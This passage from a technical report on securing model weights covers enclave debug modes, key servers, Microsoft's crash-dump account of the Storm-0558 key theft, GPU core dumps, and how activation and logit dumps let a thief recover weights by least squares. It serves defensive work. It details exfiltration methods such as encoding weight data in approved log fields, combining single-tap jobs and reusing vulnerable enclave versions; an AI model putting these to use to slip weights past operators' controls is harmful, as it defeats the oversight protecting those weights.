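Research nodes resemble the debug modes of trusted execution environments. Most of these environments, also called enclaves, are now whole virtual machines, according to the Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026). Debug mode enables the breakpoints and traces that production mode disables, but anyone else who controls the machine can use them.

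An operator can offer both modes if the weights only ever enter the production one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a design for this, written with the security company now called Irregular:

1. The operator stores the weights in encrypted form, and a separate key server holds the key.
2. When the enclave starts, the hardware measures its program. The enclave creates a temporary pair of keys and puts the public one in its signed attestation.
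3. The key server verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs.
4. If they match, the server encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key. Only that enclave can open it.

With Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, for example, engineers build the program into an image file and measure it, so they can give the key server the expected measurements in advance.

To keep the weights out of a debugger, the attestation must show when debug mode is on, and the key server must reject any attestation that does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug enclave can decrypt the weights, they can probably be decrypted outside any enclave too. The key server must check the GPU in the same way, because a production enclave on the main processor would give little protection if it passed the weights to a GPU in NVIDIA's unprotected developer mode.

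| | Production mode | Debug mode |
|---|---|---|
| Breakpoints and traces | Off | On |
| Key server | Releases the key | Refuses |
| Weights | Protected | Synthetic |
| What the engineer sees | Approved debug output | Everything |

A debug enclave is most useful for finding faults caused by the protected environment itself. For example, a program that works on an ordinary machine may fail inside an enclave because a file is missing or it can't reach a network service. An engineer with a debugger and synthetic weights can find such a fault quickly.

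When the operator installs a fix for the logging software, it also has to remove the old version from the key server's list. Suppose version 12 of the filter has a bug that lets free text through, and version 13 fixes it. If the list still includes version 12, a thief can start that version, obtain the weights key and exploit the bug. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave" attack.

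Anyone who can edit the list can bypass these protections by approving their own program. For the models most worth stealing, RAND therefore recommends generating and storing the key inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest logging every use of the key. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the key server offline except when an approved program needs to load the weights.

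### Approved programs that keep secrets

Attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that the program is harmless. *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* (Husain and Nguyen, 2026) demonstrates this with two small servers that imitate parts of PCC. Both servers resized photographs and were on the client's list of approved programs. For all 27 test photographs, they passed the same checks and returned identical files. But the second server also ran one training step on a small copy of each photograph and kept part of the gradient.

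The picture could be recovered from that gradient because, in the first layer of the server's network, the gradient for a neuron's weights equals the input multiplied by the gradient for that neuron's bias (a constant the neuron adds), which is a single number. For example, if the input is (3, −1) and the bias gradient is 0.5, the weight gradient is (1.5, −0.5), and dividing it by 0.5 gives (3, −1). The server kept about 48 KB for each photograph, and Husain and Nguyen used this data to rebuild the 64 by 64 pixel copy almost perfectly. The extra work delayed the typical response by at most about 2 milliseconds.

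The experiment ran on ordinary software containers, so it is not evidence that Apple keeps anyone's photographs. The hidden data also stayed on the server. To get it out through a log filter, the program would have to disguise it as permitted records. If each record had one 4-byte number that the program could choose freely, a single picture would take 12,288 records. Husain and Nguyen recommend blocking permanent storage and outgoing connections wherever the program doesn't need them, and having independent reviewers check what the program does.

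Other critics question who controls the attestation. Trail of Bits noted that Apple effectively owns the keys that sign the reports, and *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, calls the guarantees questionable because Apple both runs the service and vouches for it. Public clouds have a similar weakness. *SoK* (2025), a review of the market-leading providers, found that they all keep control of critical parts of the software customers must trust, and that some intervene in attestation. Apple now relies on at least two independent vendors to vouch for the components on Google's machines that could leak user data.

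This objection matters less when a company protects its own weights from its own researchers, because the company is entitled to control the keys. It still matters for insider threats, because an employee who could sign a release and add it to the key server's list could approve a program that leaks.

### Apple's fixed code and a researcher's daily graphs

Filtering Apple's logs is easier than filtering debug outputs from protected weights would be. Apple describes its filter, splunkloggingd, as a protection against "accidental data disclosure". Apple writes the programs that fill in the log fields, and its reviewers can read those programs before each release. With protected weights, the researcher's graph would influence the values in those fields. A filter can confirm that an operation number lies between 0 and 1023, but it can't detect whether the graph produced 417 to encode part of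 a weight.

Attestation has the same gap. The enclave program in Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design is a general loader that can run many models and rarely needs to change. A loader for research graphs could work the same way, but it would receive each graph as input after being measured, so the attestation would be identical for a benign graph and a malicious one. The operator could have the loader record a hash of every graph, which would at least show afterwards which graphs had run.

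Apple can also change its log fields slowly, because its programs are the same on every node and change only with a release. A researcher may submit several new graphs in a day and can't wait for a review each time she wants a different tap. The operator would need one list of fields that suits almost any graph, such as the failing operation's number and type, the memory in use, and a flag showing whether each tap's values are finite. Reviewers could approve that list once, but they would also have to limit how many records each researcher receives.

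## Microsoft's crash dump: debug data carried out of an isolated network

Apple's PCC nodes lose their crash files when they restart, but Microsoft's engineers studied their crash files on a separate debugging network. In September 2023, Microsoft named one of these files as the probable source of a serious theft, in which the thieves took a signing key rather than model weights. Six months later, it admitted that it had never found a file containing the key, and nobody has established how the thieves got it.

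### What the key opened

In May and June 2023, hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft calls the group Storm-0558. The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) links the group to the Chinese government.

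The group forged login tokens. Normally, when someone logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token that names the user and signs it with a secret key. The mail server checks the signature and opens the mailbox. Anyone with the key can sign a token for any user and skip the login. Microsoft had created the key the group used in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in the mail system's checks let tokens signed with it open government and business mailboxes too.

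### The account of September 2023

Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) traced the theft to April 2021, when the system that signed consumer tokens crashed. The crash produced a dump, a copy of the program's memory at that moment, and the key was supposedly in it. Engineers then moved the dump from the isolated production network to a debugging environment on the corporate network, which is connected to the internet. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment. In this account, every safeguard along the way had failed:

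| Safeguard | How it was said to have failed |
|---|---|
| Policy kept keys inside the production network, where staff could not use email or browse the web | Engineers moved the dump out, believing it contained no key |
| Software redacted secrets from crash dumps | A race condition left the key in |
| Other systems checked dumps for keys | They missed it |
| Scanners searched the debugging environment for credentials | They missed it too |
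| Corporate accounts required secure logins and devices | The hackers compromised an engineer's account |
| Logs could have shown who copied the dump | Microsoft no longer had them, because of its retention policies |

A race condition is a fault in which the result depends on which of two steps finishes first. For example, one part of a program might copy its memory just before another part erases a secret. Microsoft didn't describe the steps involved, but it said it had fixed the race condition and the failures to detect the key. It called the dump "the most probable mechanism" of the theft.

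### The correction of March 2024

On 12 March 2024 Microsoft added a correction to the same page, saying it had found no crash dump containing the key. It said the race condition had affected whether a dump could leave the signing environment, not whether the key could be in it. This left no explanation for why redaction would have failed. Microsoft also withdrew its statement that moving the dump was standard practice. It had meant only that its rules at the time, unlike its current ones, did not prohibit the move, so the move "could have happened".

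The Cyber Safety Review Board found that Microsoft had no evidence that the key was in any crash dump, or that anyone had copied it from one. Microsoft realised that its September account was inaccurate soon after publishing it, and told the Board so in November 2023. It corrected the account four months later, after the Board had repeatedly asked about its plans. Until then, customers could believe that Microsoft had found and fixed the leak.

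Microsoft's leading hypothesis is still that mistakes let key material leave the signing environment, and that the hackers reached it in a debugging environment through an engineer's account. That hypothesis doesn't require a crash dump. According to the Board, Microsoft had come to consider the dump no more likely than other explanations. It was investigating 46 of them, including an insider who stole the key when it was created and a quantum computer that could break the encryption.

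The date of the theft is also unknown. Storm-0558 had access to an engineer's account between April and August 2021 and searched Microsoft's documents for information about identity systems. Microsoft believes this intrusion led to the theft because it knows of no other intrusion by the group, but it has no direct evidence. No one has established whether the group took other keys. In April 2025, Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) still referred to methods that "we suspect the actor used". Its July 2026 successor, *Securing our future* (2026), doesn't mention the theft.

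### Removing secrets after the copy

The case therefore isn't evidence that a crash dump leaked a key. But the weaknesses described in Microsoft's first account are real, whether or not they played a part in this theft.

A crash dump copies whatever is in memory, including data that has nothing to do with the crash. Redaction comes afterwards, so the software has to recognise every secret in the copy. Suppose a signing program's memory contains:

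```
1.  "request 5512 failed"
2.  "BEGIN PRIVATE KEY" followed by the key as text
3.  the same key as raw numbers, ready for arithmetic
```

A scanner that looks for the standard heading finds the second item but misses the third, which has no heading and looks random. Deleting everything that looks random would also remove compressed data that an engineer might need. Microsoft said in its correction that it was still finding limitations in its scanning tools.

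An operator scanning for weights has the advantage of knowing their exact values, but the bytes that store those values depend on the number format. In hexadecimal, the weight 0.5 is stored as 3800 in fp16 and as 3F00 in bf16, so a search for the first pattern misses the second.

Keeping the secret out of the program that might crash is safer. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends storing keys in isolated systems, such as hardware security modules where feasible. Such a module can sign a token on request without releasing the key, so a dump of the requesting program can't contain the key. Microsoft moved its token-signing keys into these modules in 2024. An operator can protect keys this way but not weights, because a GPU needs the weights in its own memory to compute with them. For weights, the operator has to control what the dump copies.

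### Secrets in a support system

A confirmed theft from the same year shows the risk when troubleshooting files end up in a less protected place. Okta provides login services to other companies, and its support system held files attached to customers' support cases. Some were recordings of web traffic that contained session tokens, which keep a browser logged in. *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System* (Bradbury, 2023) reports that an intruder accessed files belonging to 134 customers and used the tokens to take over sessions at five of them.

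Okta's investigators overlooked the downloads for 14 days. They searched the logs for files opened through a support case, but the intruder had gone directly to the system's list of files, which produced a different kind of log entry. They found the downloads only after a customer gave them a suspicious network address.

These files held login tokens, not weights, but an operator could make the same mistake with crash dumps from protected machines. If engineers move a full dump elsewhere to study it, the new location needs the same protection as the original environment.

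### What a GPU dump would contain

GPUs can write crash dumps too. According to NVIDIA's *Coredump Attributes Control API*, a dump includes by default every memory region the dump software can access. Kaichao You (2025), in *CUDA Core Dump*, a guide for developers of the model-serving software vLLM, puts the size for a large model at hundreds of gigabytes. If the model with 174 billion weights ran on eight GPUs, each would hold about 43.5 GB of weights, and full dumps from all eight would contain the whole model, along with any activations and prompts in memory. A thief could open the dumps with NVIDIA's debugger on a machine without a GPU.

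The operator can choose smaller dumps:

| Setting | What the dump records | Weights it could hold |
|---|---|---|
| Default | All accessible GPU memory | The GPU's full share, 43.5 GB in this example |
| Memory left out | The failing code and the state of its threads | Those in the registers, at most about 28 MB on an A100 chip |
| Log only | No dump file, only a log of the error type, location and function calls | Practically none, if the operator controls the text |

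Registers are the small stores where a GPU keeps the numbers it is working on. None of NVIDIA's settings for shrinking a dump refers to registers, so a dump that leaves out the contents of memory presumably still includes them. An A100's registers could together hold about 14 million 16-bit weights.

Small dumps can still be useful. GPU code runs in units called kernels, and the main program often notices a kernel's failure only later, so the error message points to the wrong place. Kaichao You tested two programs that accessed memory illegally. In both cases, a dump without the memory contents showed which kernel was responsible.

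Core dumps also helped vLLM's developers with a real bug. One kernel was written as if two of a model's dimensions were always equal, but they weren't in a new model, GLM-4.5V. The error message wrongly pointed to the code that GPUs use to exchange data, but the dump identified the right kernel, which was enough to fix the bug. For harder faults, You recommends reproducing the problem in a small example, which a researcher could try with synthetic weights.

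A dump can also help with a hang, which checkify can't report. vLLM's *Tracing Hanging and Complicated GPU Kernels Down To The Source Code* describes how to trigger a dump by hand, again without the memory contents, while a kernel is stuck in an endless loop. The operator would have to trigger the dump inside the environment. Dumps wouldn't help with the researcher's overflow, because a GPU treats infinity and NaN as ordinary results and doesn't crash.

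NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks all GPU core dumps, so an operator who relies on it can't take even the small ones while running the real weights. Only the unprotected developer mode allows core dumps.

### The second dump and other traps

When GPU dumps are enabled, a GPU crash also crashes the host program by default, and the operating system may write a second dump of the host's memory. An operator who removes the GPU memory from the first dump could easily overlook the second. Host memory may contain weights on their way to the GPU, other researchers' prompts, and passwords for other systems. In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, it could also contain the key that decrypts the weights.

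Kaichao You found little useful information in these host dumps, so the operator loses little by disabling them. NVIDIA has a setting that keeps the host program from crashing, but Kaichao You warns that the job can then continue past the GPU error with corrupted data. Turning off host dumps in the operating system avoids that problem.

The operator also has to control the dump settings. NVIDIA lets the file name setting contain a command that receives the dump, for instance to compress it, so anyone who could change this setting could run their own command on the machine that holds the weights. The operator can keep the settings fixed by choosing them before the GPU software starts, because they then permanently override any that a program requests later.

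### Why a size limit protects weights but not keys

A signing key takes up a few kilobytes at most. The example model takes up 348 GB, which is 174 million times the size of a 2 KB key. Qwen3.5, an open model on which NVIDIA has tested its confidential mode, has 397 billion 8-bit weights, or about 397 GB.

Suppose the operator limits each crash file to 1 MB. A thief would need at least 348,000 files to steal the whole model, but one file could hold 500 copies of the key. Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. A log-only report like the one in You's example takes up several hundred bytes and a 256-bit encryption key only 32, so any limit that allows the report would also allow a key of that size.

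The weights' size makes them harder to steal, but a leaked key could defeat even that protection. A thief who already has an encrypted copy of the model, perhaps from a backup, needs only the 32-byte key to decrypt it. The operator therefore has to keep keys out of debug output altogether.

Unlike stolen weights, a stolen key stops working once its owner cancels it. Microsoft had planned to retire the 2016 key in March 2021, a month before the crash described in its first account, but it delayed this and then stopped replacing such keys after a cloud outage. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that regular replacement would have made the key useless by 2023, and it suggested replacing keys automatically, for instance every month. When Microsoft cancelled the key in June 2023, the group almost immediately went back to phishing.

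The theft of model weights may also be harder to detect than the theft of a key. Storm-0558 had to present its forged tokens to Microsoft's servers, where the State Department noticed unusual access to its mailboxes. Someone who steals a model can run it privately, so the operator may have to rely on its own records of what left the environment. The Board recommends keeping access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years afterward. With a complete record of the size of every output, an operator could show that too little data had left for anyone to have copied the whole model, but couldn't rule out the theft of something as small as a key.

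## Activation dumps: recovering weights from what goes in and out of each layer

An operator who records the size of every output also needs to know how many bytes a thief would need to recover the weights. A full crash dump can contain the weights themselves. An activation dump contains no weights, but someone who has both the inputs and outputs of a weight matrix can calculate the matrix.

A thief with an activation dump can recover a layer's weights using ordinary prompts, whereas the thief who copied a matrix through NNsight had to feed in an identity matrix or other chosen inputs. Forbidding chosen inputs therefore doesn't prevent the activation dump attack.

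### Solving for the matrix

Take the same 2-by-2 matrix as in the NNsight example, and suppose a dump contains its inputs and outputs for two tokens:

```
W =  3  −1        token 1:  input (2, 1)   output (8, 3)
     2   5        token 2:  input (1, 3)   output (9, 14)
```

The thief has the four vectors but not W. If they call the two numbers in W's first column a and b, the first entry of each output gives an equation:

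```
2a +  b = 8
 a + 3b = 9
```

The only solution is a = 3 and b = 2. The second entries, 3 and 14, give the second column in the same way.

To recover the weights, the thief needs enough independent input vectors, meaning that none of them is a linear combination of the others. If the second token's input had been (4, 2), its output would have been (16, 6), and the second equation would only have repeated the first. Then a = 4 and b = 0 would fit as well as the true weights. Each column of W has as many unknown weights as the layer has inputs, so the thief needs that many independent input vectors.

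For a whole dump, the thief stacks the recorded inputs as the rows of a matrix X and the outputs as the rows of Y, so that Y = XW. They will usually have more rows than they need, and because of rounding no W will fit them all exactly. Least squares finds the W that makes the total squared error, ‖XW − Y‖², as small as possible. At the minimum the derivative with respect to W is zero, which gives

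2Xᵀ(XW − Y) = 0, and therefore W = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY,

where Xᵀ is X with its rows and columns swapped. The inverse exists exactly when the inputs span the input space. If the layer also adds a constant to each output, the thief attaches a 1 to every input and solves for the constants as an extra row of W, which takes one more token.

### As many bytes as the weights

Now take a realistic layer with 4,096 inputs and 16,384 outputs, stored in 2-byte numbers. The thief needs 4,096 independent input vectors, one per token:

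| | Numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4,096 × 16,384 | 134 MB |
| Recorded outputs | 4,096 × 16,384 | 134 MB |
| Recorded inputs | 4,096 × 4,096 | 34 MB |

The dump is 168 MB, 1.25 times the size of the weights. About 3,000 words of English contain the tokens needed to produce it, so a single long prompt could be enough.

The outputs are as large as the weights for a layer of any shape, because the thief needs one output vector for each row of the matrix. The size of the inputs varies with the layer's shape. A layer with 16,384 inputs and 4,096 outputs has the same number of weights, but the thief needs 16,384 tokens, and the recorded inputs take up 537 MB. The thief can leave the inputs out of the dump if they can be calculated from data the thief already has, such as an earlier layer's output.

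A cleverer method couldn't require much less data, since nobody can reconstruct 134 MB of unpredictable numbers from 1 MB. Trained weights can be compressed a little, and a thief who already has an earlier version of the model may need only the differences. Otherwise, copying a model exactly takes about as much activation data as the model's size, so a limit on total output slows this attack about as much as it slows direct export of the weights.

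An honest debugging request can supply enough data for a thief to recover weights. In the model with 768 taps, the tap after each layer's first normalisation records the inputs to three 12,288 by 12,288 matrices, and the taps on the queries, keys and values record their outputs. One training step covers 8,192 tokens, which is too few to solve for matrices with 12,288 inputs, but two steps are enough. Full dumps from one layer's four taps over two steps take up 1.6 GB and determine all three matrices, which total 906 MB. A researcher might well want to compare these dumps to find out why the second step failed.

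Her single dump after attention in layer 41 was safer because it recorded only one point for one step, which doesn't determine any matrix. But a thief could request one tap per job, using the same prompts each time, and combine the inputs and outputs outside. This is another composition attack, and a reviewer who judged each dump separately would miss it.

### Rounding and inputs that are too similar

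The identity trick recovers a matrix exactly, but least squares may not. Suppose the inputs for two tokens are (1, 1) and (1, 1.01), and the true weights are 3 and 2, so the outputs are 5 and 5.02. If the dump rounds outputs to two significant digits, both become 5.0, and the best fit gives weights of 5 and 0. A rounding error of 0.4% in one output makes both weights badly wrong because the two inputs are so similar.

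Mathematicians call such a problem ill-conditioned. Its severity is measured by the condition number, the ratio between the recorded inputs' overall size in their largest direction and in their smallest. In the worst case, the rounding error is multiplied by this number. Rounding to bf16 changes a number by up to about 0.4%, so a condition number of 250 could raise the error to about 100% and make the result in the smallest direction useless.

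The thief can reduce the error by recording more tokens, because rounding errors partly cancel. A hundred times as many tokens should reduce the error about tenfold, but for the layer described above they would take up 17 GB instead of 168 MB. Since the weights are themselves 16-bit numbers, rounding each estimate to the nearest 16-bit value gives the exact weight once the error is less than half the gap between neighbouring values.

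The thief can also ignore the weakest directions. The copied matrix is then wrong for inputs that ordinary text rarely produces, so the errors seldom affect the model's answers.

An operator could round the dumps more coarsely to make recovery harder. But this would also hide small numerical differences from an honest researcher, including the ones TTrace looks for.

### Functions between the matrices

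Besides matrix multiplications, language models contain nonlinear functions such as softmax, which turns attention scores into proportions, and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. These functions have few weights or none, and their formulas are public. If the dump records the values going into and out of a matrix, the thief can ignore the rest of the model when solving for that matrix.

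A tap after a ReLU gives less information, because a zero shows only that the ReLU's input wasn't positive. If half the outputs are zero, the thief gets half as many equations for each column and needs about twice as many tokens.

Least squares can't recover two matrices separated by a nonlinear function if no tap records the values between them. The feed-forward blocks in the 768-tap example have this structure. The first matrix in each block turns 12,288 numbers into 49,152, a nonlinear function changes each of them, and the second matrix turns them back into 12,288. The taps record what enters and leaves the block but not the 49,152 numbers in the middle. The two matrices hold two-thirds of the layer's weights, so least squares alone couldn't recover most of the model, even with full dumps from all 768 taps.

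One more tap in the middle of the block would remove this protection, even if it recorded values for only 12,288 tokens. The thief could use those values to solve for the first matrix, then calculate the middle values for other tokens from the block's recorded inputs and use them to solve for the second matrix.

### Shuffled activations

In private inference, a company runs a secret model on a customer's secret prompt, and cryptography is supposed to hide the weights from the customer and the prompt from the company. Computing the nonlinear functions under encryption takes about 75% to 90% of the total time, so some systems deliberately send the activations to the customer, who applies the nonlinear functions without encryption and sends the results back. This makes inference tens of times faster, but it also gives the customer the inputs and outputs of every weight matrix.

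Several published designs tried to prevent weight theft by shuffling each activation vector into a new random order before sending it to the customer. The customer can still apply functions such as GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, because they treat each number separately, and the company restores the order afterwards. But the customer can no longer tell which number belongs to which weight. The designs relied on there being far too many possible orders to guess, since even a vector of 100 numbers has more than 10¹⁵⁷.

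In May 2026, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference*, showed that an attacker doesn't have to guess. Suppose two vectors contain almost the same numbers in different orders:

```
 2.00    1.00   −3.00
−3.01    2.01    1.00
```

An attacker who obtains many nearly identical vectors can put their entries into one common order by matching the closest values. The attacker never learns the original order but doesn't need it. The recovered matrices have their rows and columns in a different order from the originals, but the model gives the same answers as long as neighbouring matrices use the same order.

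Li and colleagues tested the attack on two small open models, Pythia-70m and GPT-2. At the system's default precision, they matched more than 99% of the numbers correctly. They then solved for the weights by least squares, and the results mostly differed from the original weights by between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻² in L1 norm, a measure based on absolute differences. The attack took about 33,000 queries for Pythia-70m and 49,000 for GPT-2. They estimated that these queries would cost less than $1 per model at commercial prices.

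They also measured perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts a text (lower is better):

| Version | Pythia-70m | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.81 | 21.11 |
| Stolen | 44.46 | 47.92 |
| Stolen, then briefly trained | 32.43 | 21.15 |

The stolen copies initially performed clearly worse than the original, so the errors in the weights were large enough to matter. At most six minutes of further training restored nearly all of the lost performance.

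The attack needed vectors similar enough to match, but their similarity also made the least-squares problem ill-conditioned, which reduced accuracy. Li and colleagues compensated by collecting 16 times as many vectors as the widest layer has inputs, and by ignoring directions in which the inputs hardly varied. An ordinary activation dump would not require matching, since its values are not shuffled, and would avoid the ill-conditioning because different texts produce more varied vectors.

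The $1 price is also a poor guide to how much of an output cap an attack would use, because commercial providers charge for tokens of text, not for activations. For one GPT-2 matrix with 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, the recorded inputs alone came to about 64 numbers per weight.

Nobody has reported this attack on a frontier model. The weights recovered from GPT-2 were less accurate than those recovered from the smaller Pythia-70m, and Li and colleagues expect accuracy to fall further as models grow.

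The amount of computation is unlikely to stop a thief, though. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026) used linear algebra to attack a design for running a company's model on a customer's machine. An ordinary GPU does most of the computation with shuffled weights, while an enclave keeps the order secret and adds noise to hide some of the values it sends to the GPU. To save time, the enclave mixes its noise from a small fixed set of vectors, which made the noise possible to remove. Saini and colleagues recovered one layer's secrets from LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes and showed that the method scales to models with 405 billion weights. But the attacker in this design already has the shuffled weights, so the result doesn't show how accurately least squares would recover a large model's weights from activations.

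### Recovering the last layer from its outputs

An attacker can learn a lot about a language model's last layer from its outputs alone. This layer multiplies a final activation vector by a matrix to produce logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary. If a model has a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 8,192 numbers determine all 100,000 logits, so the logits can't all vary independently.

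A model with a width of 2 and a vocabulary of three tokens shows the effect. Suppose the third logit is always the sum of the first two:

```
prompt 1:  (2, 1, 3)
prompt 2:  (1, 3, 4)
prompt 3:  (3, 4, 7)
```

The third vector is the sum of the first two, and every further prompt will also give a combination of those two. The number of independent vectors, called the rank, is 2, which equals the model's width. The vectors also show how the columns of the last matrix relate to one another.

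Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this fact to extract the first precise information about weights from commercial language models. Rounding makes every vector look slightly independent of the others, so they looked for the point where the remaining variation drops suddenly to the level of rounding error. For LLaMA 65B, an open model they ran with 16-bit numbers, this method gave the model's width of 8,192 to within 2.

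An attacker who sees only the logits can recover the last matrix W only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible square matrix G, because multiplying an activation h by W gives the same logits as multiplying hG by G⁻¹W. A tap on the final activations would remove this uncertainty, because the attacker would then have both the layer's inputs X and its outputs Y.

Commercial services didn't return complete logits, but several returned the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise or lower the score of any token. Carlini and colleagues combined these two features to reconstruct the rest. With OpenAI's permission they tried the attack on five of its models:

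| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the last matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. The researchers then deleted the data from the attack. OpenAI and Google both changed their services to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, as one defence, forbidding the use of the two features in the same request, because the attack was ten times cheaper with both.

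An operator who lets researchers return complete logits as tensors would give a thief an easier starting point than any of those services did. A thief could find a width of 8,192 from slightly more than 8,192 logits, a subset of the vocabulary, for each of slightly more than 8,192 prompts, or about 134 MB of data. If the operator treats the width as secret, it would also have to limit how many logits each researcher receives.

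In 2024, Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their attack beyond one layer because of the nonlinear functions in earlier layers. An activation dump makes that extension easy because it exposes the inputs and outputs of those functions.

### Working from the outside

Without an activation dump, an attacker trying to steal the weights has to infer the intermediate activations from the network's inputs and final outputs. Cryptographers have studied this problem mostly on small networks whose only nonlinear function is ReLU. As the input to such a network changes steadily, the output follows a straight line until a ReLU switches on or off, which bends the line. By finding many of these bends and measuring how the slope changes at each, an attacker can work out the weights one layer at a time, starting with the first.

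*Navigating the Deep* (Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues, 2025) was the first paper to carry out this kind of extraction from start to finish on a network with eight hidden layers. One test network read images of 784 pixels, had eight neurons in each hidden layer and returned a single number, using about 6,700 weights in total. The attack needed roughly 300 million queries and about 1.75 hours of computing. It recovered 99.7% of the weights that affected the output, but the missing ones affected the output for about a quarter of possible inputs.

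With an activation dump that recorded the values before each ReLU, 785 suitable inputs, one for each pixel and one for the added constants, would be enough to recover every layer. When Liu and colleagues reached the last layer in their attack, they already knew all the earlier ones, so they could calculate its inputs and recover it by least squares in 0.01 seconds without new queries. An activation dump would make the other layers much easier to recover because it supplies the inputs and outputs of every layer, so each could be solved the same way.

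Small errors also build up when an attacker has to recover one layer before starting on the next. The network in this test used 64-bit numbers, which are far more precise than the 16-bit numbers common in language models, but rounding was still the main obstacle. With an activation dump, the attacker can solve for each matrix separately, so an error in layer 1 doesn't affect layer 2.

Keeping the architecture secret doesn't reliably stop these attacks. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) guessed each layer's width in turn and used clues from the attack to tell when a guess was right (*Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*). They recovered the widths of all their test networks. One with two hidden layers of 64 neurons took about 8 million queries and 44 minutes.

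Researchers have begun to extend weight recovery from ReLU networks to parts of language models. The result closest to the untapped feed-forward blocks comes from Hasan and Vassilev (2026), in *Curvature Cryptanalysis of Smooth Transformer Feed-Forward Networks*. They assumed an attacker could send chosen vectors into one feed-forward block of an image model and read the output. The GELU activation lacks ReLU's sharp bends, so they measured how the output curves instead. With 8,193 queries, they recovered the directions of the first matrix's rows with an average match above 0.91, where 1 is perfect.

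The number of queries grows with the square of the block's width. If the same formula held at a width of 12,288, the attacker would need about 300 million queries and would have to collect 7.4 TB of output to recover 2.4 GB of weights. Leaving out the middle tap therefore protects the block if the operator also limits total output.

*Cryptanalytic Extraction of a Single Full Transformer Block under Finite Precision* (Zheng, Chen and Dong, 3 December 2026) reported an attack on a complete block with attention, normalisation and a feed-forward part. The attacker chose the vectors that entered the block and saw only its output for the last token. The largest blocks had about a million made-up weights, and the recovered copies' outputs differed from the originals by at most 0.8% in bf16.

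The attack can't separate the query matrix from the key matrix, because only their product affects the output. Dumps of the queries and keys would reveal both matrices, but a thief doesn't need to separate them to run the model.

The amount of data shows how much an activation dump helps:

| What the attacker sees | Output numbers needed per weight |
|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs of each matrix | 1, plus any recorded inputs |
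| Chosen inputs and last-token output of a whole block (Zheng and colleagues) | About 67 to 120 |
| Inputs and final output of an eight-layer ReLU network (Liu and colleagues) | About 44,000 |

The three settings differ too much for an exact comparison. Better attacks may reduce the lower two figures, but the top figure can hardly fall much further. An operator can make the thief's task many times harder by keeping full dumps inside the environment, even while still returning final outputs.

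### Partial dumps and trained copies

A dump with too few tokens to recover a whole matrix still reveals part of it. For the layer with 4,096 inputs, 1,024 independent tokens take up 42 MB and reveal exactly what the matrix does to any combination of the recorded inputs. Those inputs cover a quarter of the possible directions, but they may account for much more than a quarter of what the layer does in practice, because activations don't use all directions equally. Carlini and colleagues found that the final activations of the smallest GPT-2 effectively use 757 of their 768 dimensions. A thief doesn't need the weights for directions that never occur to get a working model.

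The operator could release only some entries of each output. Each entry has its own column of weights, so releasing 100 of the 16,384 entries would reveal 100 columns, and the outputs would take up only 0.8 MB of the dump. But a thief could ask for a different 100 next time.

Even the norm of a layer's output leaks a little about its weights. The squared norm, ‖xW‖², depends on x and on the matrix WWᵀ, which for this layer has about 8.4 million independent entries. Each norm gives one equation for those entries, so a thief who collected 8.4 million norms for suitable inputs could recover W up to a rotation of its outputs. This is hopeless at one norm per job, because it would take 8.4 million jobs, but a graph that returned a norm for every token would make it feasible with about 34 MB of output.

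Many thieves would be satisfied with a model that behaves like the original. They could train a copy to reproduce the recorded activations as well as the final answers, which is a more detailed form of distillation. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer chosen from K options carries at most log₂ K bits. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 therefore carries at most 17 bits, whereas an activation vector with 8,192 16-bit entries can hold 131,072 bits. Much of that may be redundant, but it includes information about how the model reached its answer.

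Several of the experiments combined calculation with training. Hasan and Vassilev kept the directions they had recovered and trained the block's remaining weights. When they replaced the original block with this copy and left the rest of the image classifier unchanged, it gave the same answer as the original more than 92% of the time. Rounding the block's outputs or adding noise made the directions much harder to recover, but taking larger steps between test inputs restored the average match to above 0.9. An operator therefore can't assume that a small amount of noise will protect the weights.

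A copy can behave much like the original network without having the same weights. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt small networks from predicted labels, with help from hidden activations, gradients and some of the true weights. When they removed one use of the true weights, they recovered the signs of the weights less accurately, but the copy still agreed with the original on most predictions. On two networks trained on photographs, agreement was only 56% and 58%, so even this access didn't guarantee a close copy.

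None of these experiments measured how many activations a thief would need to copy a frontier model's behaviour. The number could be far smaller than the least-squares count, especially if the thief starts from a good open model and wants only one of the protected model's abilities.

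## Gradient dumps: what derivatives reveal about weights

A training graph computes gradients as well as activations. If the loss suddenly jumps mid-run (a loss spike), the researcher will want to see the gradients from the steps just before it. What a thief could learn from that output depends on which gradients the operator releases.

### Two gradients from one layer

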